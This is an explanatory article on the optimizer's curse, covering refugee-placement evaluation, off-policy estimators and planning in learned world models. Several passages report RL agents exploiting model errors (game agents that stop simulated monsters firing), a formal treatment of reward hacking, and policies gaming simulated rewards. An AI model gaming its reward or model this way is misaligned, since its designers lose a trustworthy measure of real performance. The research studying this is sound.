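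The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 new ones to 43 locations, repeating the assignment 250 times. With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 study, the predicted gain was around 60%. A penalised logistic regression and a random forest gave smaller but still false gains. Those two did worse than the boosted trees in other versions of the simulation, so these results don't establish a ranking of the methods.

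They also tried a check that Narges Ahani and colleagues had used in a 2021 study of refugee placement. The check refits the model on many resampled versions of the training data and evaluates the same assignment with each new model. For the logistic regression, the false gain was at least as large as before. For the boosted trees, it shrank but remained large. It mostly disappeared for the random forest, but not in some other versions of the simulation. A narrow range of results across resamples therefore shows only that the model is stable, and the gain may still be false.

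### Evaluation without a model

If the historical actions were random, an analyst can evaluate a new policy without predicting any missing outcomes. *Inverse probability weighting* uses only the people whose historical assignment matches the new policy, and weights each by one divided by the probability of that assignment.

Suppose an agency assigned each of 1,000 refugees at random, with an 80% chance of city A and a 20% chance of city B. A new policy would send the 500 who speak English to A and the other 500 to B.

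- About 400 of the English speakers actually went to A, and 200 of them found work.
- About 100 of the others actually went to B, and 30 of them found work.

The plain employment rate among these 500 people is 46%, but English speakers are overrepresented. Each person who matched in A counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and each who matched in B counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The estimate is

(200 × 1.25 + 30 × 5) / 1,000 = 40%.

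This is the correct average of the two groups' rates, 50% and 30%. The analyst must know the assignment probabilities, and every assignment the policy recommends must have had some chance of happening. The policy must also be chosen using separate data, because otherwise the weighted outcomes include the luck that helped select it.

The method becomes very noisy when there are many possible actions. With 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have been placed where a new assignment would send them. If a third of them find work, the standard error of the estimated employment rate is about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 24,000 refugees. Unequal probabilities usually increase the error, because one person in a rarely used location can get the weight of a hundred people.

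Bastani and colleagues consider datasets of intermediate size the most dangerous. They are large enough to fit a model that looks accurate, but too small for a model-free check to provide convincing evidence against it.

### Combining a model with observed outcomes

*Doubly robust estimation*, also called augmented inverse probability weighting, starts from the model's predictions and uses the matched people to correct them. The estimate is

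average over all people of [prediction for the new action + (1 if matched, otherwise 0) × (outcome − prediction) / probability].

In the two-city example, suppose the model predicts a 60% employment rate for the English speakers in A and 40% for the others in B. The model-based value of the policy is 50%. But the matched people did 10 points worse than predicted in both groups, so the correction is

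(400 × 1.25 × (−10) + 100 × 5 × (−10)) / 1,000 = −10 points,

which gives 40% again. If the probabilities are right, errors in the model average out, however bad it is. In large samples the estimate is also right if the model is correct and the probabilities are wrong, hence the name "doubly robust".

A good model reduces the noise, because prediction errors vary less than outcomes do. The reduction can be small for an outcome like employment, because even someone who knew that a refugee had a 40% chance of finding work couldn't say whether they would.

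### The refugee results re-evaluated

Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to both groups of refugee researchers before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with model-free and doubly robust estimates, using the original data and assignments from 2018 and a newer dataset covering all of 2016. About 34% of the refugees in each dataset actually found work.

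The table gives the estimated gain in the employment rate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. "Pooled" means the researchers treated all locations with less than 1% of placements as a single location, so that more people match.

| Data and assignment | Model-based | Inverse probability weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
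| Original study, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| 2016 arrivals, assigned all at once | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| 2016 arrivals, assigned all at once, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |
| 2016 arrivals, assigned as they arrive | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |

The estimated gain was positive in all ten such comparisons in the paper, and the model-based estimate was higher than the doubly robust one in only three. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results.

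The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that the assignments probably help and the model-based figures show no consistent sign of being too high. But four of the ten intervals from inverse probability weighting include zero, and the ten comparisons reuse the same two groups of refugees. The doubly robust interval for the original study is wide enough that the true gain could be 3 points instead of the predicted 13. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the paper's variance formula treats each person's placement as independent, while the agency places whole families together.

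The assignment probabilities are also an assumption. Bansak and colleagues say that the agency placed refugees without family ties in a way unrelated to their expected employment, although some case officers may have considered characteristics that are in the data. They therefore repeated some estimates with probabilities that depend on those characteristics, and still found gains. If officers also used unrecorded information, neither set of estimates would correct for it.

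Bansak and colleagues suggest that their original models may have avoided the large false gains of the simulation because they shrink predictions towards the average and so understate real differences between locations. Suppose a refugee has a 50% chance of finding work in one city and 30% in another, but the model predicts 45% and 35%. The agency picks the right city and gets a better result than predicted. In the ridge regression example, by contrast, the penalty created a difference that didn't exist. Shrinkage can therefore make a model-based evaluation too low or too high, and an evaluator can't tell which from the model's accuracy on past placements.

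A randomised trial would be a more direct test. If an agency assigned 500 refugees with the algorithm and 500 in the usual way, the estimate would use everyone's outcome, and the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, or somewhat more because families move together. That is precise enough to detect a gain of 8 or 9 points, whereas an estimate from 1,000 historical records spread over 43 locations is not.

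## Why planning in a learned model invites the same error

A refugee agency places each person once, but many other agents act repeatedly, and each action affects the situation they face next. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from rewards how to act in these settings. Some agents do this with a *world model*, a learned predictor of how the environment responds to their actions. They look for a policy that does well inside the model, which is a form of model-based evaluation.

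### A machine that may break down

At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next states depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's decision rule is its *policy*, which gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a policy is its expected *return*, the sum

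r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r_t is the reward at step t. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is also the largest possible return, which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

The simplest way to fit a world model is to count how often each next state followed each state and action. A policy's fitted value is its expected return inside the model, and its realised value is its expected return in the environment. An agent following the plug-in rule adopts the policy with the highest fitted value. Reinforcement learning researchers call this rule *certainty equivalence*.

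Suppose an agent runs a machine that earns 1 per step at full speed and 0.8 at reduced speed. At full speed it has a 5% chance of breaking down at each step, after which it earns nothing. At reduced speed it never breaks. With γ = 0.9,

- full speed is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.90
- reduced speed is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8.

The agent knows the rewards and knows that reduced speed is safe, but it has only 20 observations of the machine at full speed. There is a 36% chance that these include no breakdown. In that case, the fitted model gives full speed a breakdown probability of zero and a value of 10, so the agent runs the machine at full speed and gets 6.90. The optimism is 3.10, and the agent gets 1.10 less than it would by always using reduced speed.

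If the data include even one breakdown, the agent chooses reduced speed and gets the 8 it expects. Over many such datasets, it expects 8.72 on average but gets 7.60, which is less than the 8 it would get by ignoring the data and always choosing reduced speed.

### The highest of several noisy values

A planner usually calculates an action's value as its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. In practice, the planner treats the action with the highest estimate as the best, so the optimizer's curse can arise at every step of the plan.

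Researchers have studied this most closely in Q-learning, which learns action values directly from experience, without a world model, but takes the same maximum. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated value of action a in state s. After the agent takes the action, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes the estimate by

α × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Updating one estimate from others in this way is called *bootstrapping*. It lets an overestimate in one state spread to the states that lead to it.

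*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) illustrates the problem with roulette. A player can make any of 170 different one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or leave the table for a payoff of zero. After a bet the player faces the same choice again, with a discount factor of 0.95. Using a learning rate of 1/n for the nth trial of an action, Q-learning valued each bet at more than $22 after 100,000 trials of every action.

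The first few trials show how this happens. Suppose one bet on a single number wins $35 on the first trial, and another loses $1 on both the first and second trials. On the second trial, Q-learning adds 0.95 × 35 to the losing bet's reward, because the winning bet can be made next and its estimated value is now $35. The losing bet's new estimate is the average of −1 and −1 + 33.25, or about $15.60.

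Later losses correct the overestimate very slowly. Once the bets have similar estimates, it shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−0.05), so halving it takes about a million times as many trials. A player who trusted the estimates would keep betting forever, which is worth about −$1.05, while walking away is worth zero. Van Hasselt also tried a learning rate that falls more slowly, which reduced the estimates to about $9.60 but did not make them negative.

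His remedy, the *double estimator*, keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, learned from separate experience. When updating A, the agent uses A to pick the best next action and B to estimate that action's value. A company can do the same with an A/B test by choosing the winner on one half of the data and measuring its effect on the other.

The double estimator can underestimate the value of the best action. If two actions are truly worth 1 and 0, and A picks the wrong one 20% of the time, B's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.8. This hardly mattered in the roulette example, where Double Q-learning converged much faster than Q-learning. In a small maze with very noisy rewards, Double Q-learning led to much better policies than Q-learning, even though after 10,000 steps its value estimates were about as inaccurate.

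Noise in the rewards is not the only possible cause. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove a result for errors of any kind. Suppose m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates average zero across the actions, with a mean square of C. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least

√(C/(m − 1)).

For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and −3 have a mean square of 3, and the highest estimate is too high by √(3/3) = 1. The researchers also fitted curves to exact action values at a few states. The highest curve was still too high almost everywhere, because each action's curve was wrong in different places. More flexible curves matched the known values better but were less accurate between them.

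An overestimate does no harm if it is the same for every action, because it doesn't change how the actions rank. But errors usually differ between states and actions, and bootstrapping then spreads false information about which states are worth reaching. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that this happens in Q-learning agents that play Atari games. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning.

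### Errors that accumulate over steps

Even for a single fixed policy, a small error in the model can cause a large error in value. Let δ be the most probability that the model puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. If the machine breaks 5% of the time and the model predicts that it never breaks, δ is 0.05.

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits the gap between a policy's fitted and realised values. In its classic form, for known rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

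γδ/(1 − γ)².

The horizon appears twice because the model can make an error at each step, and each error can affect all later rewards. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in predicted rewards matter less. If every predicted reward is off by 0.01, the value is off by at most 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ is 0.99.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the classic bound is far too large at long horizons. It lets the model misplace a further δ of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. They instead keep track of how much the real and predicted distributions overlap. After one step the two share at least 1 − δ of their probability, and after t steps at least (1 − δ)^t. The expected rewards at step t can therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t. Discounting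 these differences and adding them up gives

B = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)) = δγ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ))).

No smaller bound is possible, because some environments reach it, including the machine at full speed. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, B is 3.10, exactly the optimism in the example. The table shows both bounds for a model error of 0.01.

| γ | Largest possible return | Classic bound | Tight bound B |
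|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a horizon of 10 steps, a 1% error can change a policy's value by up to 8% of the largest possible return, and at 100 steps by up to half of it. For 1,000 steps, the classic bound is ten times the largest possible return, so it doesn't rule out any possible change in value.

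The lemma also limits how much the agent can lose by planning in the model. For any alternative policy, the realised value of the alternative minus that of the chosen policy is the sum of three differences:

- the alternative's realised value minus its fitted value, which is at most B
- the alternative's fitted value minus the chosen policy's, which is at most zero, because the agent chose the highest
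- the chosen policy's fitted value minus its realised value, which is at most B.

Both the shortfall and the regret are therefore at most 2B. In the machine example this limit is 6.2, whereas the agent lost 1.10.

The lemma doesn't determine the direction of the errors. The optimizer's curse makes overestimates more likely for the chosen policy, but the earlier proof assumed unbiased estimates, and values computed from a fitted model are usually biased. Twenty observations give an unbiased estimate of the machine's breakdown rate, but the resulting value of full speed averages 7.49, compared with a true value of 6.90, even before the agent chooses anything. This is because an estimate of zero breakdowns raises the value by more than an estimate of 10% lowers it. The bias can also be downward, for instance if the machine starts out broken and the agent must estimate the chance of repairing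 it.

### States with little data

A world model is usually most accurate in situations that were common in its training data. The policy that looks best in the model may lead to situations that were rare or absent in that data.

Suppose an agent has tried one action 1,000 times and knows that it succeeds 60% of the time. It has tried twenty other actions only four times each, and each of these actually succeeds 30% of the time. There is an 83% chance that at least one of the twenty succeeded three or four times out of four. If so, the agent would choose an action with an estimated success rate of at least 75% but succeed only 30% of the time, half as often as with the familiar action.

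If an agent can keep collecting data, overestimating an action is a temporary mistake, because the agent will try the action and see it fail. Underestimating a good action may last longer, since the agent has no reason to try it again. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset collected by another policy, so it can't correct either kind of mistake before being deployed. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe *distributional shift*, the mismatch between the training data and the situations a new policy encounters, as one of the central challenges of the field.

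As in the earlier dose example, the model's average accuracy on its training data doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose a delivery robot took the main road in 9,990 of 10,000 recorded steps and a shortcut in the other 10. The model misplaces 0.1% of the probability for steps on the main road and 50% for steps on the shortcut. Its average error is 0.15% on the data but 25% for a policy that spends half its time on the shortcut.

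*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma that uses the average error on the data instead of the largest error anywhere, and adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. An agent can keep that term small by staying close to the old policy, but this rules out some possible improvements. Other methods subtract a penalty from the predicted reward where the model is uncertain.

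### Planning less far ahead

Errors accumulate as an agent plans further ahead, so an agent with a poor model might do better with a shorter horizon. The discount factor that defines the agent's goal is fixed, but it can plan with a smaller one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that this can improve the realised value, in addition to saving computation.

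Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.6 now and action B gives 0.5. All later rewards are the same after either action, but the model predicts 0.002 more per step after B.

- With γ = 0.99, the false advantage is worth 0.002 × 99 = 0.198, so the agent picks B.
- With γ = 0.9, it is worth 0.002 × 9 = 0.018, so the agent correctly picks A.

A shorter horizon also makes an agent undervalue real long-term advantages. If B truly led to 0.01 more reward per step, that gain would be worth 0.99 at γ = 0.99, well above the 0.1 lost at the start, so B would be the better action. An agent that planned with γ = 0.9 would value the gain at only 0.09 and pick A.

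Jiang and colleagues explain that a lower discount factor γ helps by limiting overfitting. With known rewards and γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in each state can be optimal (if there are no ties). As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities, so there are more policies that the planner could select by mistake because of noise in the estimated probabilities. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 policies that pick one action in each state, and at least 256 of them could be optimal when γ is close enough to 1.

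They also prove an upper limit on the loss from planning in a model fitted to n observations of each state and action. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − p, the loss is at most

(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + 2/(1 − γ)² × √(log(2SAK/p) / (2n)),

where γ* is the true discount factor, γ is the one used for planning, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and K is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the cost of looking less far ahead and shrinks as γ rises. The second is the cost of the model's errors, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best γ should therefore lie somewhere in between and rise as data accumulate. The formula can't be used to find it, because the limit is too loose. With γ* = 0.99, 10 states, 2 actions and 20 observations of each pair, the limit is about 100 or more for every γ, and no policy can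 lose more than 100 anyway.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. As they raised the planning discount factor, the fitted value of the chosen policy kept rising, but its realised value rose and then fell. With between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each, the best planning discount factor was on average no higher than about 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of about 3 steps, compared with 100 for the true factor. The best planning discount factor increased with the amount of data in almost every environment.

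An agent doesn't know the best factor in advance, so the researchers suggest choosing it by cross-validation. The agent plans in a model fitted to part of the data and scores the policy in a model fitted to the rest. In their tests, this did nearly as well as the best fixed factor at every sample size. The scores are biased for the same reason as the machine's estimated value, so cross-validation may work less well elsewhere.

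The same trade-off appeared when the model was accurate but the planner could only sample from it. On a standard test problem, a tree-search algorithm did best at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories it simulated.

The random environments probably favour short horizons. Each action can lead to any of five states chosen at random from ten, so its effects fade quickly. In the machine example, a shorter horizon makes things worse because the harm from running at full speed comes later. With a planning factor below 0.83, the agent would choose full speed even if it knew the breakdown rate exactly.

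### Models that reverse the ranking of policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when an agent can be sure that its model won't mislead it about which policies are better. The paper calls a model and the true environment *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

- π has a higher value than π′ in the environment
- π′ has a higher value than π in the model.

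This definition depends only on how the policies rank. A model that overstates every policy's value by 5 is very optimistic but not exploitable, since the agent would still choose the best policy.

By the main theorem, reversals are almost unavoidable when the agent can adjust its policy freely. The theorem applies if the set of policies includes some policy together with every slight change to its action probabilities. Unless the model then ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does, it reverses at least one pair. The exceptions are degenerate cases in which all policies have the same value in the model or in the environment. Outside these cases, a model that treats some unequal policies as equal must also reverse another pair.

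To see why, suppose a policy takes a certain action with probability p in one state and q in another. Near the current policy, the two values change as follows.

| Change | Effect in the environment | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Raise p by 0.01 | +0.020 | +0.010 |
| Raise q by 0.01 | +0.010 | +0.020 |
| Raise p by 0.01 and lower q by 0.015 | +0.005 | −0.020 |

The model correctly predicts that raising either probability helps, but it reverses the ranking for the combined change. Such a combination exists whenever the directions of steepest improvement differ between the model and the environment. The paper proves that if these directions agree throughout even a small region of policies, the two rankings agree everywhere. This part of the proof relies on a policy's value being a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so the values in a small region determine the values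 everywhere else.

The theorem still holds if the agent considers only policies close to the best, or only nearly deterministic ones. But if every policy it considers has a realised value within 0.1 of the best, a reversal among them can lower realised value by at most 0.1.

The definition is modelled on one that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers specified but badly on what they wanted. In their definition, the environment is fixed and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite ways. The 2026 paper derives the inevitability result for reward hacking from the same theorem. It also shows how to turn any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking, by keeping the true environment and rewarding each action in each state by how much more often π′ takes it than π does. This new reward favours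 π′ over π, reversing their ranking under the original reward. Because the new reward is built from the two policies after the fact, this mathematical link doesn't mean that agents prone to one problem are prone to the other.

Some errors in a reward function can't be reproduced by any error in a world model. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing the left button and another rewards pressing the right button, whatever the state. The two rank the policies "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders. But an error in predicting the next state can't change either policy's value, so no world model can reverse either ranking.

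For any finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, some imperfect reward function never reverses the order of any two policies on the list. The 2026 paper finds no such guarantee for world models. Its counterexample consists of three policies that every possible model ranks correctly, which makes the result less worrying.

### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. A pair of policies counts only if the environment prefers π by more than ε and the model prefers π′ by more than ε. Write J for the value in the environment and Ĵ for the value in the model. The two conditions are

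J(π) − J(π′) > ε

Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) > ε.

Adding them and regrouping the terms gives

[J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)] > 2ε.

Each bracket is the gap between one policy's values in the environment and in the model. Each is at most B by the simulation lemma, so 2B must be greater than 2ε. If B is no larger than ε, no such pair can exist.

It remains to find the longest horizon at which B is no larger than ε. With h = 1/(1 − γ), the tight bound becomes δh(h − 1)/(1 + δ(h − 1)). Setting this equal to ε and solving for h gives the *safe horizon*,

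H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the most that the agent can earn in a single step,

H = [2 + √(0 + 400)] / 2 = 11 steps.

An agent with a discount factor of up to about 0.91 therefore avoids reversals larger than 1. At a discount factor of 0.91, the largest possible return is 11, so a reversal of 1 is about 9% of the maximum.

As the model becomes more accurate, an agent can safely plan further ahead. How much further depends on whether the tolerated error in value is a fixed amount or a share of the largest possible return.

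| Model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the largest possible return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

Planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate if the allowed error in value stays fixed, or about ten times as accurate if the allowed error grows in proportion to the planning horizon.

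The agent's loss is at most 2B, which is 2 at the safe horizon in the example, and it can exceed ε even there. If the value of π is 1.5 higher than that of π′ in the environment but 0.1 lower in the model, the pair doesn't count as a reversal at a tolerance of 1, but an agent that picks π′ still loses 1.5.

The paper presents its result as consistent with Jiang and colleagues', since both imply that the horizon should be shorter when the model is worse. But the safe horizon is based on comparing values that use the same discount factor in the model and in the environment. If the agent's goal extends over 100 steps and it plans over 11, the theorem's guarantee covers its ranking of policies by their 11-step values. The agent may still choose a policy that does badly over 100 steps, and the first term of Jiang and colleagues' limit accounts for that loss.

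### How much the theorem implies in practice

The theorem proves that some pair of policies is ranked in the wrong order. It doesn't show that training will end at the worse policy, or that the difference between the two is large. A planner compares only some of the possible policies, and it might never choose either policy in that pair.

The paper's examples show how much the size can vary. They have three states and a discount factor of 0.9, so the largest possible return is 10. In one, the model misplaces up to 81% of the probability, but the pair is exploitable only up to a tolerance of 0.66, compared with the 8.8 that the tight bound allows. In another, the model misplaces up to 64%, and the pair is exploitable up to 4.35, compared with a bound of 8.5. A third model is wrong by up to 14% and ranks all the tested policies correctly, although the bound allows a reversal of 5.6. Planning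 beyond the safe horizon is therefore not necessarily harmful.

The paper also gives a simpler rule, that the horizon should be less than √(ε/δ). This in effect replaces B with δh², which can exceed the largest possible return. In the two exploitable examples, δh² is 81 and 64, although no policy can earn more than 10. The tight bound never exceeds the largest possible return, but at long horizons it comes so close that it guarantees almost nothing. In the earlier table, for example, it reaches 909 out of 1,000.

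The results cover environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can see the current state. Most robots, and most agents that learn from images, fall outside this description. Even in a small environment, δ is hard to establish because it is the largest error for any state and action, including those the agent has hardly ever tried. Estimating a single 50% chance with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 observations. To rely on a δ of 0.01, an agent needs at least that accuracy for every action in every state.

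## Measured gaps in AI agents that use learned models

A researcher who trains an agent inside a world model can measure how much the model overstates the agent's performance by comparing the agent's score in the model with its score in the real environment. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) made this comparison for a simple video game and found that some agents with nearly perfect scores in the model were useless in the actual game.

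### An agent that never learned to dodge

In the game, monsters throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train a network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. They then trained a small policy entirely inside this model and tested it on 100 real games.

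The model gives probabilities for what happens next and draws an outcome from them. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draws are, usually by dividing the log-probabilities by the temperature. Suppose the model gives a monster a 10% chance of throwing a fireball. At a temperature of 1, the chance stays at 10%. At 0.5 it falls to 1.2%, at 0.1 it falls to about one in 3.5 billion, and at 1.15 it rises to 13%.

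| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |
| Random policy | | 210 | |

The agents trained at the two lowest temperatures did slightly worse than a random policy, by 17 and 14 steps. Scores varied enough between games that these differences could easily be due to chance, but the training clearly didn't help.

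At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model never threw a fireball, whatever the agent did, so the agent had no reason to learn to dodge. In early experiments, agents also found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the model from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that their agents had access to the network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

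More randomness makes these tricks unreliable, so the agent gains more from learning to dodge. It also makes the model harder than the real game, which is why the agent trained at 1.15 did better in the real game than in the model. With too much randomness, the agent can't learn much. The best temperature depends on the game and can't be chosen from scores in the model, where the highest score came at 0.10, the setting with the worst real score in the table.

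### Short simulations and frequent replanning

Another remedy is to keep each simulation short. MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a policy on short simulations that start from states the agent has actually visited. If a model misplaces 1% of the probability at every step, its prediction can misplace about 14% after 15 steps and nearly all of it after 1,400. But the agent then needs a separate estimate of the value beyond the end of the simulation, and that estimate can also be wrong.

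Short simulations are still common. In *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024) estimate that around 15 to 20 steps is the reasonable maximum for their type of model. They tried to look further ahead by adding a second model that predicts in larger jumps, but the agent did not outperform traditional methods. They name model exploitation at the coarser level as a central obstacle. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), WoVR, a recent method for training robots, starts its simulations from selected frames for the same reason as MBPO, to limit how far errors build up.

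An agent can also replan at every step, an approach called *model predictive control*. It plans a few steps ahead, takes the first action, observes what happens and plans again. Errors in the predicted state can't accumulate while the agent acts, because each plan starts from a fresh observation. But replanning doesn't correct the model. In the earlier example of the machine that may break down, an agent whose model assigns breakdowns zero probability will choose full speed every time it replans, until the machine breaks.

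*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) combines short simulations with replanning. The agent takes five action sequences from a learned policy, adjusts each one to raise its predicted return, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, tested over three training runs with ten episodes each. Spieler and Behnke think this is probably because the agent looks only a short way ahead, and say that replanning may also help.

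The result is encouraging but covers only one task, on which the agent averaged 147 points out of a possible 1,000. Returns may be easier to predict accurately when there is little reward. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, they found that TD-MPC2, a related planning agent, overestimated values early in training and underestimated them at the end. They also report that looking further ahead, or spending more computation on improving each plan, sometimes made performance worse.

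### Penalties for uncertain predictions

An agent can also avoid situations in which its model is unreliable. These are usually identified by training an *ensemble*, several models fitted to the same task, and checking where their predictions disagree. Suppose the models predict an average reward of 1.0 for action A and 0.8 for action B, with a disagreement of 0.5 for A and 0.05 for B. The larger disagreement suggests that the prediction for A is less reliable.

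- MOPO (Tianhe Yu and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the predicted reward. With a multiple of 1, A is worth 0.5 and B 0.75, so the agent picks B.
- MOReL (Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, 2020) stops the simulation when uncertainty exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the agent can't plan through A at all.

Both methods resemble Smith and Winkler's correction, which discounts noisy estimates more than precise ones. They work only if the models' predictions differ where they are wrong. If 20 observations of the machine at full speed include no breakdowns, neither will any resample of them. An ensemble of models that estimate the probability of a breakdown by counting breakdowns in the resampled data will therefore all give zero, so there is no penalty.

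Spieler and Behnke tested a penalty based on disagreement between several value estimates. Disagreement was a good warning sign on the dog task, where episodes with more of it had much lower returns (rank correlation between −0.80 and −0.93). But penalising it had mixed effects. Removing the penalty from their own agent made little difference on three of four tasks, and on the fourth it raised the success rate from 67% to 100% (one more successful training run out of three). Adding the penalty to TD-MPC2 cut its average score on eight humanoid tasks from 761 to 166, almost entirely because the agent stopped doing well at a reaching task. A penalty can therefore steer an agent away from actions that would have worked.

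Researchers now use similar filters when they train robots inside video models, which generate footage of what a robot's actions would lead to. *WoVR* (2026) warns that these models can show plausible but physically impossible successes, which training then rewards. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate the reliability of each stretch of generated video and gives unreliable stretches less weight. On two tasks with a real humanoid robot, this training raised the average success rate from 67.5% to 80.0%. How strict the filter should be is still an open question. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* notes that a strict threshold discards useful simulations, while a loose one admits situations that the model can't predict.

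### New data from the agent's own attempts

The most direct remedy is to try the policy in the real environment and retrain the model on what happens. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) did this with a game where two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes of towers. The policy learned only from 1,400-step simulations, far longer than MBPO's recommended length. Real games provided data for the world model and tested each new version of the policy.

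At first the policy won no real games. Longer simulations and changes to the reward raised its win rate to 34%, but further training in two runs repeatedly reduced its wins from about 30 in 60 test games to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Nothing that Kieto measured inside the model tracked the decline, and the simulated reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. The heroes had stopped fighting because the model gave them too much reward for playing safe.

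Kieto made two changes that stopped the collapse and raised the win rate to 70%.

- *Retraining.* The original model predicted the right number of fallen towers in the games it had learned from, but 1.79 times too many in the policy's own games. Retraining on recent games brought the error within 16%. With everything else about the training held fixed, the retrained model was worth 9.2 percentage points of win rate (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7).
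- *An anchor.* A penalty kept the policy's action probabilities close to those of the best policy so far, as judged by real games. This is shrinkage towards a policy that is known to work.

Some errors remained after the retraining. The model reproduced only 17% of the stuns in real games, and its heroes died less often than in real games by a factor of 2.4. The policy won mostly by putting pressure on towers across the map, with little coordinated fighting, and Kieto infers that the policy learned the parts of the game the model represents well.

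This is one researcher's report on one game, but the testing was careful. Kieto chose policies on one set of games and reported results on another. The policy that looked best before the retraining loop began won 45% of the games used for selection but only 34% of the second set, a clear example of the optimizer's curse.

A robot's first training data usually come from human demonstrations, which contain few failures. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, say that video models trained on such data are too optimistic. They retrain the video model on the robot's own attempts, including failed ones, and use it to generate many more attempts. A second model picks out the apparent successes, and the policy learns from these and from the real successes. Real success rates rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and the researchers attribute an 11.6-point improvement to the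 generated attempts. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also retrains its video model on attempts by each updated policy.

Keeping only apparent successes can make a small error in the video model much more serious. Suppose the model shows every true success correctly but shows 10% of failures as successes. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time, only about 2% of the selected attempts are false successes. If it succeeds 5% of the time, about two thirds of the selected attempts are false successes. Accurate predictions of failure therefore matter most when the policy is poor.

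### Correcting a model with human judgements

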